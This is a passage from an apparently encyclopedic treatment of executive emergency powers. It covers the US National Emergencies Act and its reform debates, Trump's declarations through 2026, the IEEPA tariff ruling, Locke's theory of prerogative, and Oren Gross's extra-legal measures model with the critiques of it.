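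The reasoning in *Chadha* appeared to cover the National Emergencies Act too, because a concurrent resolution passes both chambers but never reaches the president. Two weeks after *Chadha*, the Court affirmed, without a full opinion, a decision against a two-chamber veto over Federal Trade Commission rules.

In 1985 Congress replaced the concurrent resolution with a joint resolution, which the president can veto. Senator Charles Mathias, who had co-chaired the emergency committee with Church, sponsored the change. He said that a matter this serious called for the full lawmaking process. He also thought the change would make little practical difference. If both chambers wanted to end an emergency and the president did not, they would be "at the same point of impasse" under either procedure, and Congress could then override a veto or withhold money.

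The second argument works only if a president could have ignored a concurrent resolution. Under the 1976 text, he could not lawfully do so, because the emergency ended once both chambers had passed the resolution. After 1985, the president could veto a resolution that both chambers had passed.

In *Back to Good*, written while he was a law student at Columbia, Samuel Weitzman argues that Congress gave up more than it needed to. He distinguishes regulatory legislative vetoes from political ones, such as a veto over a president's use of crisis powers, and reads *Chadha* as leaving room for political vetoes. He concedes that the Court would probably have rejected this reading in 1983 and would reject it today.

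Congress never removed the concurrent resolution from the War Powers Resolution, and in June 2026 both chambers used it to direct Trump to stop fighting Iran, the Senate by 50 votes to 48. The White House said the measure had "no significance", according to ABC News' *Congress passes war powers resolution, offering rare rebuke of Trump* (2026). Administrations of both parties have called the procedure unconstitutional. Another such resolution failed in the Senate after the November elections, by 48 votes to 51. Thom Tillis, a Republican who had supported an earlier effort, voted against this one. He said it would not go to the president and was "just a statement from Congress", according to CBS News' *Iran war powers measure again falls short in Senate*. Restoring the concurrent resolution to the National Emergencies Act would therefore achieve little unless the Supreme Court also reversed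 its position.

### How few votes keep an emergency alive

To override a veto, Congress needs two-thirds of the members voting in each chamber. With full attendance that means 290 of the 435 representatives and 67 of the 100 senators. A president can therefore keep an emergency going with the support of either 146 representatives or 34 senators, even if every other member of Congress votes to end it. Under Ackerman's escalator, 21 members in a chamber of 100 could end an emergency after six months by refusing to renew it.

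Every president since 1976 has had more senators from his own party than the 34 needed to sustain a veto, so an emergency he wants to keep will survive unless his party splits badly. He also benefits if Congress does nothing, because the emergency continues as long as he sends his annual notice, whereas under Ackerman's proposal an emergency ends unless the legislature acts to extend it.

The border-wall emergency of 2019 tested these rules. Congress had repeatedly refused to give Trump the money he wanted for a wall on the Mexican border, and the dispute had shut down much of the federal government for 35 days. On 15 February he declared a national emergency. The statutes he named included one that let the defence secretary call up reservists and another that let the secretary pay for construction to support them with money Congress had voted for other military projects. Trump told reporters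 that day, "I didn't need to do this. But I'd rather do it much faster."

Congress voted to end the emergency twice that year.

| Resolution | House | Senate | Vote to override the veto | Needed on that turnout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February to March 2019 | 245–182 | 59–41 | House, 248–181 | 286 |
| September to October 2019 | 236–174 | 54–41 | Senate, 53–36 | 60 |

Under the 1976 procedure, the Senate's vote on 14 March would have ended the emergency 27 days after it began. Instead, it lasted until 20 January 2021, when Joe Biden ended it on his first day as president, five days after Trump had renewed it. Weitzman reports that Trump's administration had taken $3.6 billion from 127 military construction projects to start building the border wall in 2019. Mathias had suggested in 1985 that Congress could use its control over spending to break an impasse, but Trump used the emergency to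 spend money on a purpose Congress had refused to fund.

By February 2025, members of Congress had introduced sixteen resolutions to end emergencies, and only one had become law. It ended the COVID-19 emergency on 10 April 2023. Biden had already announced that he would let the emergency end on 11 May, and he signed the resolution, so Congress shortened the emergency by a month without having to overcome presidential resistance.

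### Eleven declarations since January 2025

Trump declared eleven national emergencies between his return to office on 20 January 2025 and 24 June 2026, when the Brennan Center last updated its list. He declared three on his first day, over energy, drug cartels and the southern border. On 1 February 2025 he declared three more over drugs and migration, and used them to impose tariffs on Canada, Mexico and China. He then declared emergencies over the International Criminal Court, the American trade deficit and the government of Brazil. In January 2026 he declared two more, over Venezuelan oil revenue and Cuba.

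This is much faster than before. Presidents from Ronald Reagan's inauguration to January 2025 declared about seven emergencies per four-year term, according to a New York Times analysis carried by The Spokesman-Review. WBHM's *Trump is invoking emergency powers at a record rate* lists 14 for George W. Bush and 12 for Barack Obama over eight years each, 13 for Trump's first term and 11 for Biden's.

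Old emergencies also accumulate because successive presidents renew them. The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting* puts the number in force at 48. The renewal notices on the Brennan Center's list indicate that at least 47 were in force in June 2026, but the status of several others is unclear. Twelve of the 47 were at least twenty years old. The oldest, over Iranian government property, dates from 14 November 1979, ten days after militants seized the American embassy in Tehran.

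These totals overstate how far the country has departed from normal government. Most of the older emergencies are sanctions programmes against foreign governments, terrorists or traffickers, and Congress has largely accepted them. Goitein, who is among the Act's best-known critics, sets them aside. She finds only five declarations before 2019 that did not use IEEPA, all in response to sudden events such as the September 11 attacks. She objects that presidents now use declarations to get around Congress on long-running policy disputes. She notes that Trump declared an energy emergency when the United States was the world's largest exporter of oil and natural gas, and a border emergency after a year of falling illegal crossings. She also cites Biden's attempt in 2022 to cancel student debt under emergency powers after Congress had failed to legislate.

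Members who wanted to end some of the 2025 emergencies had to overcome the House's rules. Under the Act, its deadlines are rules of each chamber, which either chamber may change at any time. Both parties have used this power. In 2021 the Democratic majority suspended the fast procedure for a Republican resolution against the COVID-19 emergency. The resolution's sponsor, Paul Gosar, promptly introduced an identical one, and the House then suspended the procedure for every resolution on that emergency.

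In March 2025 the House's Republican majority adopted a rule under which no day for the rest of that year's session counted as a calendar day for resolutions against the emergencies of 1 February, so the committee's fifteen days never ran out. In April the House did the same for resolutions against the trade-deficit emergency, and it later extended the block to the end of January 2026.

The Senate did not change its procedure. In October 2025 it voted to end the emergencies over Brazil (52 to 48), Canada (50 to 46) and the trade deficit (51 to 47), but the House took up none of these resolutions. In February 2026 three Republicans helped defeat a further extension of the House rule blocking such votes, and the next day the House voted 219 to 211 to end the emergency over Canada. That was 71 votes short of the 290 needed to override a veto in a full chamber. A House rule can spare members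 an awkward vote, but these resolutions had little chance of becoming law even without it.

### What the tariff ruling decided

Opponents of the tariffs did better in court. On 20 February 2026 the Supreme Court held by six votes to three, in *Learning Resources v. Trump*, that IEEPA does not authorise the president to impose tariffs. The statute allows him to "regulate" importation, and the administration argued that a tariff is a form of regulation. Chief Justice John Roberts replied that Trump needed clear authority from Congress to impose tariffs "of unlimited amount, duration, and scope". *Supreme Court Rules Against Trump's Emergency Power Tariffs* (Hickey, 2026) reports that the words "regulate" and "importation" were not enough to give him that authority. Clarence Thomas, Samuel Alito and Brett Kavanaugh dissented and would have upheld the tariffs.

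The Court held that IEEPA does not authorize the president to impose tariffs, even after he has declared a national emergency. It did not decide whether drug trafficking or a decades-long trade deficit was such an emergency, and the declarations stood. Trump signed an order ending the IEEPA tariffs on the day of the ruling, and on 24 March he renewed the trade-deficit emergency for another year. He could still use that emergency to block transactions or freeze assets, which IEEPA plainly allows.

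The Court had treated Biden's debt plan similarly in 2023. It held that the statute he relied on permitted modest changes to loan terms, not mass cancellation, and it did not need to ask whether the pandemic was still an emergency. Judges routinely interpret statutes, and can do so without second-guessing a president about danger. This makes the Act's list of powers a real constraint. But it does not help when the president declares a doubtful emergency and then uses a power that the statute clearly grants, such as freezing the assets of foreign judges or officials.

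In Levinson and Balkin's terms, the ruling was a legal check but hardly a timely one, because importers had already been paying the tariffs on most countries for more than ten months.

On the day he lost the case, Trump turned to section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974. It allows an import surcharge of up to 15 per cent to deal with serious balance-of-payments problems, but the surcharge expires after 150 days unless Congress extends it. Congress had already placed on this one narrow power the kind of time limit that reformers want for national emergencies in general.

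### Making declarations lapse

The best-known reform bill is the ARTICLE ONE Act, which the Republican senator Mike Lee introduced in March 2019, during the fight over the border wall. Under his bill, a declaration would lapse after thirty days unless Congress approved it by joint resolution, and each yearly renewal would also need approval. *Chadha* is no obstacle, because the bill sets an expiry date on the power Congress delegates rather than giving Congress a veto over the emergency. The approval would pass both chambers and go to the president, who would presumably sign it.

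With every member voting, this would change the numbers as follows.

| Rule | How Congress can end an emergency that the president wants | Votes that are enough |
|---|---|---|
| The Act as passed in 1976 | A concurrent resolution | 218 representatives and 51 senators |
| The Act since 1985 | A joint resolution passed over a veto | 290 representatives and 67 senators |
| ARTICLE ONE Act | A refusal to approve or renew | 218 representatives or 51 senators |
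| Ackerman's escalator, after six months | A refusal to renew | 21 members in a chamber of 100 |

The bill would have ended the border-wall emergency in about a month if members had voted as they did in 2019. Its effect in 2025 is less certain. The Senate votes that October suggest that three of the tariff emergencies would have lapsed, but some of those senators knew that the House would not act and that the president would veto the resolutions, and they might have been more cautious if their votes had decided the outcome. The energy emergency would probably have survived, since the Senate voted 52 to 47 against ending it in February 2025. Simple majorities restrain a president least when his party controls both chambers, as it did throughout 2025 and 2026.

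Bills of this kind have attracted support from both parties without becoming law. A Senate committee approved Lee's bill in 2019. In December 2021 the House voted 220 to 208 for a larger Democratic package, the Protecting Our Democracy Act, which included a similar rule, but the Senate never took it up. In 2024 a Senate committee approved a bill by Rand Paul, another Republican, which went no further. Congress has not replaced the 1976 procedure, and Trump was still using it to renew emergencies by notice in June 2026. Any bill that fails to pass before the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

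Congress moves slowly and cannot foresee every crisis, which supporters of more presidential freedom can cite in their favor. Goitein accepts this as the reason for having emergency powers. It justifies letting the president declare an emergency quickly, but Lee's bill would already allow that. The president could act alone for thirty days, longer than the one or two weeks Ackerman proposes.

The case against requiring yearly votes is stronger for sanctions. If each of about 48 emergencies needed a vote every year, Congress could accidentally release a hostile government's frozen assets because of a crowded calendar or an unrelated quarrel. Foreign governments might also wait for the next vote instead of negotiating. In *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), which arose from the Iran emergency of 1979, the Supreme Court described frozen assets as a "bargaining chip" in the president's hands. Congress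 seems content with most of these programmes. In 2023, the House rejected resolutions from a few members to end five of the older ones. Lee's bill protected sanctions by exempting emergencies that rest only on IEEPA, but this exemption would leave most existing emergencies under the present procedure.

Another objection is that a majority in one chamber could refuse to renew a genuine emergency in order to embarrass the president. This risk is real under divided government and would be greater under the escalator, which needs far fewer dissenters. Reformers can answer that voters would punish a party that left the country unprotected, and that Congress could approve a new declaration if the danger became plain, but neither is guaranteed. Goitein's own figures show that the flexible version of the Act did little harm before 2019, because presidents rarely used it against Congress. The argument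 for flexibility depends on that restraint, which neither party's most recent president has fully observed.

Reform is also difficult because a bill to limit emergency powers needs either the signature of the president who holds them or the votes of 290 representatives and 67 senators to override a veto. Ford signed the original Act in 1976, two years after Richard Nixon's resignation, when Congress was unusually determined to limit the presidency. Congress could improve its chances by having a new law take effect after the next presidential election, so that neither party would know whose president it would bind.

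## Locke's prerogative: power to act without or against the law

The English philosopher John Locke thought that no legal text could supply every power a government would need, whereas Rossiter, Ackerman and the Congress that passed the National Emergencies Act wanted governments to find their emergency powers in a constitution or a statute. In *Of Prerogative*, the fourteenth chapter of his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), Locke argued that the executive may act for the public good "without the prescription of the law, and sometimes even against it", and he called this power prerogative. English lawyers already used the word for powers that belonged to the king alone, such as pardoning criminals and summoning Parliament. Locke included those powers in his prerogative, but he held that a king has them only in trust, for the good of the people.

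### Why the executive may go beyond the law

Locke observed that a legislature does not always sit and usually has too many members to act quickly. Its members cannot foresee every accident, so even a sensible law can do harm if officials apply it rigidly. The executive, however, is always at work, because there are always laws to carry out. Where the law gives no direction, Locke therefore lets the executive use its own judgement until the legislature can conveniently meet and deal with the matter.

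That argument covers gaps in the law. To justify acting against a law, Locke turned to natural law, the moral rules he believed bind people before any government exists. Its basic rule for governments is to preserve all members of society as far as possible. Statutes are a means to that end, so a statute should give way when obeying it would defeat the end.

Locke's example is a fire. Nobody may normally pull down an innocent man's house, but if the house next door is burning, leaving his standing may let the fire spread. Scholars disagree about who uses prerogative here, the person who pulls the house down or the ruler who pardons him afterwards. Schönegger and Sætra (2023), in *Locke on Prerogative*, point out that on either reading Locke lets the common good override a property right. The pardon reading fits the rest of Locke's sentence better, since he goes on to say that the ruler should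 be able to pardon people who break the law by an act that deserves a reward.

Locke's example also seems not to fit his purpose. He needed an act that the law forbade, but English judges had said in 1606, in a case about the king's right to dig for saltpetre, that anyone may pull down a house to stop a fire without being liable for the damage.

Locke's example of parliamentary representation better shows how far the power could reach. England had not redrawn its constituencies as people moved, and in the previous chapter Locke complained that a ruined town with hardly a sheepcote left standing sent as many members to Parliament as a whole county. He thought the king could correct this alone, because the king already had the power to summon Parliament and would only be restoring fair representation. There was no sudden danger, and the change would be permanent. Under many modern constitutions,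 an executive who redrew the electoral map alone would be seen as a threat to the system. Schönegger and Sætra conclude that Locke saw prerogative as an ordinary part of government, both in and outside emergencies.

Their modern example is less convincing. They describe Trump's 2018 tariffs on steel and aluminium, which he justified on national security grounds, as an act of prerogative. But Locke's prerogative is the power to act without the law or against it, and Trump acted under section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, in which Congress had delegated this kind of power to the president.

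Locke defined prerogative as "nothing but the power of doing public good without a rule", so a ruler who breaks the law for private ends is not exercising prerogative at all. Locke called this tyranny. He thought people could easily tell the difference by asking whether an act tended to help or hurt them. That test is harder to apply when a ruler means well but does great damage. Locke said that the people forgave good princes their small mistakes, but he did not discuss large ones.

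Schönegger and Sætra call this reasoning proto-utilitarian, because the welfare of the community can override the rights of an individual. The label fits the fire example, but Locke's rule is to preserve every member of society if possible, including the guilty when sparing them does not harm the innocent. A ruler who follows that rule cannot simply add up gains and losses.

### Good princes and the precedents they leave

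Locke supported his theory with a short history. Early communities were little larger than families and had few laws, so their rulers governed almost entirely by prerogative. The people did not object while the rulers looked after them. Then weak princes began to use the same discretion for their own benefit, and the people passed laws to limit it. Locke argued that such laws take nothing from the ruler, because nobody has a right to harm the people he governs. In passing them, the people only declare that they never meant him to have that power.

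On Locke's account, good rulers have more prerogative than bad ones. He wrote that the wisest English kings had always had the most, because the people saw what the kings were trying to do and let them break the letter of the law.

Locke also repeated an old saying that the reigns of good princes are the most dangerous to liberty. When a good king acts without legal authority, his people are grateful. His successor then cites those acts as proof that the crown has a right to do the same for whatever purpose it likes. The people may then need a long struggle, and sometimes public disorder, to establish that no such right ever existed.

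The dispute over ship money fits Locke's description, though he named no kings. English monarchs had long called on coastal towns to provide ships in wartime. From 1634 Charles I, ruling without Parliament, demanded money for ships in peacetime. He claimed that the kingdom was in danger and soon extended the demand to inland counties. In 1638 his judges ruled for him by seven to five, and several held that the king alone could judge the danger. Parliament declared the tax illegal in 1641, and civil war began the next year.

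Justice Jackson's "loaded weapon" was a court ruling, but in Locke's account a precedent can form without a court, because people did not complain the last time. An emergency act can therefore still harm later generations even if it never becomes part of the law.

Locke's remedy is to limit prerogative by statute, but he left open whether the ruler may break such a statute. A power to act against the law would seem to include a power to act against the statute that limits it. His history of prerogative suggests that the ruler must obey the statute, since the people passed it to show that they no longer trusted him with that power, but his argument from natural law suggests that the ruler may break it if enough lives are at stake.

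### No judge on earth

Locke wrote that there is "no judge on earth" to decide whether a ruler has used prerogative properly when the legislature meets only if he summons it. His theory has no independent judiciary to settle the dispute. The people are left with what he called an "appeal to heaven", which in practice means armed resistance. He took the phrase from the biblical story of Jephthah, who asked God to judge between Israel and the Ammonites and then went to war.

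Locke denied that this would lead to constant disorder. People do not rebel, he said, until the harm is so great that the majority feel it and are tired of it. This makes the check weak in an emergency, because the harshest measures often fall on a few people, such as suspects, foreigners or an unpopular minority. Locke gave even a single wronged man the right to appeal to heaven, but one man cannot defeat a government, and a majority that feels safer with him in prison will not fight for him.

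Locke also admitted that people are "very seldom or never scrupulous or nice in the point" while a ruler seems to be working for their good. Kleinerman (2007), in *Can the Prince Really Be Tamed?*, treats this apathy as a problem for Locke's theory. Schönegger and Sætra add that a large public may struggle to work out what has harmed it, and that reasonable people will disagree. Emergency measures are especially hard to judge because governments often keep the evidence secret.

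The appeal to heaven may work better as a threat. Locke told princes that rebellion was the danger they most needed to avoid, and that a wise prince need never face it. A successful rebellion would not have to end in anarchy either. *Constituent Force* (2026), an article in *Political Theory*, stresses Locke's distinction between the society, which can generate its own laws, and the government it sets up. On that reading, people who overthrow a government still have a society that can build another.

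The lack of an earthly judge is partly a result of the monarchy Locke was describing. In the previous chapter he wrote that an executive with no share in making laws is accountable to the legislature, which can replace him whenever it likes. An English king was not accountable in this way because no bill became law without his consent. A modern parliament that meets by right and can dismiss the government is a judge in Locke's own terms, so nobody has to take up arms. An American president is a harder case because his veto gives him a share in making laws, but Congress meets without his summons and can impeach him.

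### Inside or outside the constitution

If prerogative is part of the constitution, an official who breaks a statute in an emergency can claim legal authority and ask the courts to uphold it. Otherwise, he is a lawbreaker who hopes the public will tolerate what he did. Pasquino (1998), in *Locke on King's Prerogative*, credits Locke with a "systematic constitutional theory of extralegal power", which is compatible with both views, though other interpreters have mostly chosen one.

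The political theorist Leonard Feldman, surveying the dispute in *Schmitt, Locke, and the Limits of Liberalism*, reports that John McCormick and Vicente Medina place prerogative inside the constitution. Medina compares it to what the German jurist Carl Schmitt called commissarial dictatorship, emergency rule on the Roman pattern in which an existing authority commissions someone to restore the existing order. Schmitt contrasted this with sovereign dictatorship, whose holder may replace that order. Schönegger and Sætra cite Clement Fatovic's *Outside the Law* (2009) for the view that prerogative can work well alongside the rule of law.

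In *The Extraconstitutionality of Lockean Prerogative* (2006), Ross Corbett argues that prerogative is a natural power, which does not come from the agreement that creates a government, and that a constitution therefore cannot control it. Schönegger, in *The Lockean Prerogative, Natural Law, and Political Power* (2020), argues instead that the power is political, partly because Locke did not think of executive power as a single thing.

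Each side can find support in the chapter. Locke wrote that the executive has a right "by the common law of nature" to use its power for the good of society, which favours Corbett. A few paragraphs later he described prerogative as something the people "indefinitely left" in their rulers' hands, which sounds like a grant.

Feldman thinks Locke's executive fits neither of Schmitt's categories. He resembles the commissarial dictator in purpose, since he normally acts to preserve the existing order, though Feldman, following Corbett, notes that the redrawing of constituencies is an exception. But the executive also decides for himself both that a danger exists and what to do about it, which Rossiter's rules forbid. Feldman places the people at the threshold of the constitution. There is no legal procedure for obtaining their judgement, but if they accept the act, the constitution continues,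 and if they reject it, they may have to resist from outside the constitution. This seems the most accurate reading of Locke's text, and it means that an official may not know for years whether his act was prerogative or tyranny.

The dispute continues in the United States, where some scholars think a prerogative outside the constitution would be safer than a broad reading of the president's legal powers. Verbois (2024), in *The problematic but seductive call of prerogative power*, criticises attempts to bring Locke's prerogative into the American system, whether outside the constitution or within it.

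Some courts have made a similar power part of the law. *Unconstitutional Legality* (Peftinas, 2025) traces how state necessity, an idea with roots in executive prerogative and natural law, became a legal doctrine. In 1955 Pakistan's highest court invalidated years of constitutional legislation because the Governor-General, who represented the Crown, had never assented to it. To prevent chaos, the court then allowed him to validate the legislation retrospectively on grounds of necessity. Pakistan's Supreme Court later used the same doctrine to uphold the military coups of 1977 and 1999, which fits Locke's warning that a well-meant precedent could serve worse rulers.

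The Canadian case turned out better. In 1985 Canada's Supreme Court found that nearly all of Manitoba's laws were invalid because the province had enacted them only in English. The court kept them in force for the time needed to translate them into French. The judges were not extending their own power or a ruler's, and they made the exception for a specific task.

### Gross's objection

In *Chaos and Rules* (2003), the legal scholar Oren Gross treats Locke's theory as a prototype of his own extra-legal measures model, which separates an official's decision to break the law from the public's later decision to approve it. He objects that Locke merges the practical question of what will get the country through the danger with the question of whether the act is still a legal or moral wrong, even if it works. Gross argues that for Locke a good answer to the practical question also settles the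 moral one. The people have agreed in advance, tacitly and in general terms, to whatever serves the public good, so they have nothing left to decide about the particular case and the official has nothing to answer for.

Locke's text supports much of this. He wrote that whatever a ruler manifestly does for the good of the people is always just prerogative, and he did not make this depend on anyone's approval. He called the owner of the demolished house innocent but did not mention compensating him. On this account, a ruler who breaks the law for a good reason does not have to apologize, pay compensation or admit that he broke it.

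The claim that consent comes entirely in advance is weaker. Locke described prerogative as the people permitting their rulers to act against the law and "their acquiescing in it when so done". The acquiescence comes after the act, and in Locke's history of England the people watch what their kings do before deciding whether to object. Gross quotes the sentence but emphasises the permission. Feldman thinks Gross overstates the difference, because Gross himself treats the re-election of a leader who has admitted breaking the law as a form of approval. An election is also a rough way to judge a single act, since voters have many other things to decide.

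Still, people may acquiesce in a ruler's use of prerogative because they agree with it, because they are afraid or because they never learned of it. Locke did not require the ruler to disclose it, so he had no way to distinguish approval from ignorance.

In the passage on pardons, Locke distinguishes usefulness from legality. A man who breaks the law by an act that deserves a reward still needs the ruler's pardon, so he remains an offender until he receives it. But when the ruler himself breaks the law, Locke names nobody who can grant him a pardon and no point at which he must ask for one.

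## Gross's extra-legal measures model

Under Oren Gross's extra-legal measures model, an official who breaks the law to meet a grave danger must say so openly, and the public then decides whether to punish her or approve what she did. Locke, by contrast, named nobody who could pardon a ruler for breaking the law. Gross published the proposal in early 2003, as the United States was preparing to invade Iraq. He meant it for truly extraordinary occasions, alongside ordinary emergency law, and left defining those occasions for later.

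### Three premises

Gross starts from the premises that emergencies call for extraordinary responses from governments, that constitutional arguments have seldom stopped governments from responding this way, and that emergency measures tend to spread into ordinary law and stay there after the crisis.

Gross supports the claim about constitutions by citing Francis Biddle, attorney general when Franklin Roosevelt ordered Japanese Americans off the West Coast. Biddle wrote that "the Constitution has not greatly bothered any wartime President". One of Gross's examples for the claim about permanence is the set of emergency regulations that Israel inherited from British rule. Menachem Begin called them Nazi and tyrannical while in opposition, but they largely survived his own time in government.

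Gross uses these premises against two established views. The first, "business as usual", is that the ordinary constitution applies unchanged in an emergency. Gross argues that people who hold this view are either naive or hypocritical if governments will break the constitution anyway. The second, accommodation, covers every design that allows emergency action inside the law, including Rossiter's, Ackerman's and the National Emergencies Act. If emergency measures tend to stay in place, the law will allow more and more of them. Gross wants the strict rules of the first view and the flexibility of the second, and he thinks a country can have both if officials act outside the law when they need that flexibility.

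The premise about constitutions is strongest for wars, rebellions and terrorist attacks, and Gross limits his argument to these. In slower emergencies, governments sometimes obey the law, as Trump did after the tariff ruling.

### The bomb in the shopping mall

Gross explains the procedure with an extreme case. The police are certain that a suspect they are holding has planted a massive bomb in a busy shopping mall. It could go off at any moment and kill thousands, and there may be no time to evacuate. The suspect refuses to say where it is, and the police are sure that only torture will make her talk and that she will then tell the truth. Gross knows that real police would rarely be sure of any of this, and he expects the public to argue about these points afterwards.

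Gross assumes that the investigators will torture the suspect whether or not the law allows it. Afterward, they will probably deny it, say that their methods were harsh but fell short of torture, or claim that necessity made the torture legal. They might also ask a judge for a "torture warrant" in advance. If they deny it successfully, nobody answers for the torture. If one of the legal arguments succeeds, the law gains an exception that the next investigator can use.

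Under Gross's model the ban on torture stays absolute, so no judge or minister can lawfully authorise it. An investigator who tortures the suspect breaks the law. She must then fully disclose what she did and why, and the public judges her, either directly or through its representatives. She may have to resign, stand trial or pay damages. Alternatively, the legislature may pass an act of indemnity, a statute that frees officials from liability for illegal acts already committed. Voters can also ratify the torture by re-electing a president who authorised it, if the torture was a major issue in the campaign.

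Gross wants citizens to share the responsibility. Once they know what an official did in their name, they can no longer plead ignorance, and doing nothing is also a choice. If the public does not decide, the official remains liable. But Gross also lets prosecutors decline to bring charges, juries acquit against the evidence and presidents grant pardons. These rules can conflict. If a prosecutor quietly drops the case and the public says nothing, the investigator goes free even though nobody has ratified what she did.

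Ratification does not necessarily make the act lawful. A legislature can pay the damages an officer owes and still accept that he broke the law. Ratification may also leave the victim free to claim compensation, and it does not bind other countries. International law allows no exception to the ban on torture, so an investigator whose use of torture was ratified at home could still face proceedings abroad.

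### The obvious question and the tragic question

Gross borrows a distinction from the philosopher Martha Nussbaum between two questions that people often treat as one. The "obvious question" is what to do, and comparing the harms and benefits of each option can answer it. On the facts Gross assumes in the shopping mall case, the answer is to torture. The "tragic question" is whether any available option is free of serious moral wrong. In the mall case none is, because the investigators must either torture a person or let thousands die, and torture still wrongs that person even if it does less harm.

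The political philosopher Michael Walzer had described the same predicament as the problem of "dirty hands". His moral politician orders torture and admits it was wrong, whereas a moral person outside politics would refuse to torture, and an immoral politician would order it and pretend his hands were clean. Walzer was mainly interested in how to judge the moral politician, and Gross adds a procedure for deciding what should happen to her.

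The distinction also separates Gross from people who think law has no place in a grave crisis. In *Models of extra-legality*, Gross and Ní Aoláin (2006) contrast the model with the view of Dean Acheson, a former US secretary of state, who said that the US naval quarantine of Cuba during the 1962 missile crisis was "not a legal issue". Gross's model treats such an act as a legal issue, and an official who thinks the law forbids it must say so and accept the consequences.

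The two questions are harder to keep apart when the public votes. Suppose everyone agrees that the investigator saved the mall. If the public sends her to prison, the next investigator may let a bomb go off, so citizens have a practical reason to forgive her even if they think she did something terrible. Gross suggests in a footnote that it may be best not to enforce the law fully in every case. A court might convict her but impose a light sentence, which would recognize the wrong without deterring future investigators. But the lighter the usual sentence, the less it deters officials who have weaker reasons for breaking the law.

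### How uncertainty is meant to deter

Gross relies on officials not knowing whether the public will forgive them, because officials who could count on forgiveness would have a licence to break the law. With hindsight the public may think the danger was smaller than the official believed, or that the rule she broke was too important to break, or it may misjudge the case. Gross adds that the more important the right an official violates, the less confident she should be of approval. *Extra-legality and the ethic of political responsibility* (2009), his later reply to critics, has an epigraph saying that this burden would stop officials from acting in all but the most extraordinary circumstances, and that "that's the point".

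Gross offers no formula for this, and the inequality that follows is this reference's own illustration. Let *B* be the benefit the official expects from breaking the law, *p* the chance of ratification and *S* the sanction if the public refuses. Let *c* be the cost she bears even if the public ratifies, such as legal fees and damage to her reputation. She acts when

*B* > *c* + (1 − *p*)*S*

With *B* = 10, *c* = 1 and *S* = 30, she acts only if *p* is above 0.7. The table shows the benefit she must expect at other values of *p*, with *c* and *S* unchanged.

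| Chance of ratification | She acts if she expects a benefit above |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16 |
| 0.7 | 10 |
| 0.9 | 4 |
| 1.0 | 1 |

The size of the sanction matters as much as the uncertainty about ratification. If *S* were only 5, an official who expected a benefit of 10 would act even if she were certain that the public would refuse to ratify her action, because the total cost would be 6. The model therefore deters officials very little in a country where they are seldom punished for illegal acts.

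A more serious difficulty is that *B* is the official's own valuation. An investigator who believes that thousands are about to die may put it at 100, and then no value of *p* in this example will stop her. Gross wants that result if she is right, but an investigator who is equally sure and has arrested the wrong person will also put it at 100. The threat of punishment therefore holds back officials who doubt their own case but not overconfident ones, who are often more dangerous. A president might also count his own re-election as a benefit, though the public would not.

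The deterrent also works only if the public is more likely to forgive justified acts than unjustified ones. If the public forgives popular acts whether or not they are justified, officials will learn to act on popularity instead.

### Breaking the rule instead of bending it

Gross expects his model to make the ordinary law stronger. A judge who fears that a strict ruling will cost lives is likely to read a constitutional right narrowly, and that reading will then apply to everyone, including people unconnected to the emergency. If officials can break the law in an extreme case and answer for it, the judge can uphold the right in full. Gross quotes Justice Joseph Story, who wrote for the US Supreme Court in 1824 that the government might have to act suddenly outside the law and that the legislature would then no doubt indemnify the official. Story wrote that the court had only to decide whether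 someone had broken the law and, if so, to compensate the injured party.

Gross makes a similar argument about precedent. A government can cite a lawful act as authority for repeating it, whereas an admitted breach is recorded as illegal. Justice Jackson refused to call the wartime exclusion of Japanese Americans constitutional for this reason. Locke's warning about good princes counts against this argument, and Gross concedes that an extralegal act can set a political precedent. But he thinks such an act is unlikely to become law unnoticed if the official has admitted it and the public has debated it.

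Mark Tushnet, another American constitutional lawyer, makes a similar proposal in *Defending Korematsu?* (Tushnet 2003), which discusses the same wartime case. He describes the cycle of wartime restriction and later regret that Ackerman thought too slow to rely on, and attributes it to the difficulty of deciding under uncertainty and to predictable errors of judgement. He thinks the country learns from each episode and that later violations have been smaller. He "defends" *Korematsu* only ironically, as part of this learning. In future emergencies, he would prefer officials to act openly outside the constitution, so that everyone can see the measures are exceptional. If lawyers justify the measures as constitutional, people may come to think of them as normal.

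Tushnet's proposal is less detailed than Gross's. He relies on a political culture that learns over decades, whereas Gross wants a verdict on a particular official's act. Tushnet's history also raises a doubt about his proposal. Americans came to regret the exclusion of Japanese Americans even though the Supreme Court had upheld it, so a country can apparently learn from an emergency measure even if no one admitted at the time that it was illegal.

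### Dyzenhaus and the loss of legality

The legal philosopher David Dyzenhaus thinks Gross gives up on law too early. He argues in *The Constitution of Law* that law is a moral resource even under great stress, and that judges, legislators and the government can work together to keep emergency action under the rule of law. Britain's Special Immigration Appeals Commission is an example of what such cooperation can produce. When the government wants to deport someone on secret evidence, a security-cleared lawyer can challenge the evidence for that person, who is not allowed to see it.

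Dyzenhaus also fears that Gross concedes too much to Carl Schmitt, who held that no legal norm can govern a true emergency. *The compulsion of legality* (2009) starts from Schmitt's claim that emergencies expose the limits of law and so discredit liberal democracy, which is committed to the rule of law. If Gross agrees that officials must sometimes step outside the law, he seems to accept much of Schmitt's argument. Gross rejects the comparison. He agrees with Schmitt that legal rules presuppose normal conditions, but denies that a crisis frees officials from them.

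According to *Extra-legality and the ethic of political responsibility*, critics accused Gross of "brazen lawlessness" and of putting officials in a legal black hole, where the law does not constrain them. These accusations do not fit the investigator in the shopping mall, because the ban on torture applies to her throughout and she may go to prison for breaking it. Gross argues that a public confession even reinforces the ban, since she can hardly admit to breaking a rule without admitting that it applied to her.

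The description fits the suspect's position better. She has a legal right not to be tortured, but nobody can enforce it while the investigators are ignoring the law, and any compensation will come after the harm. Dyzenhaus's institutions could protect a person in advance if the government planned to deport him next month, but they could do little in the hour before a bomb goes off. Someone who holds Dyzenhaus's view would presumably keep torture illegal, but would still have to decide what to do with an investigator who used it.

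### Ackerman and the risk of escalation

Ackerman objected that officials who publicly embrace lawlessness may be unable or unwilling to stop. In the mass panic after a terrorist attack, he argued, a government that treats breaking the law as a virtue has every reason to keep people frightened. He thought that Gross and Tushnet left a country with a choice of "legally normalized oppression or a lawless police state". He also thought the risk unnecessary, since he did not expect terrorists to bring down the state.

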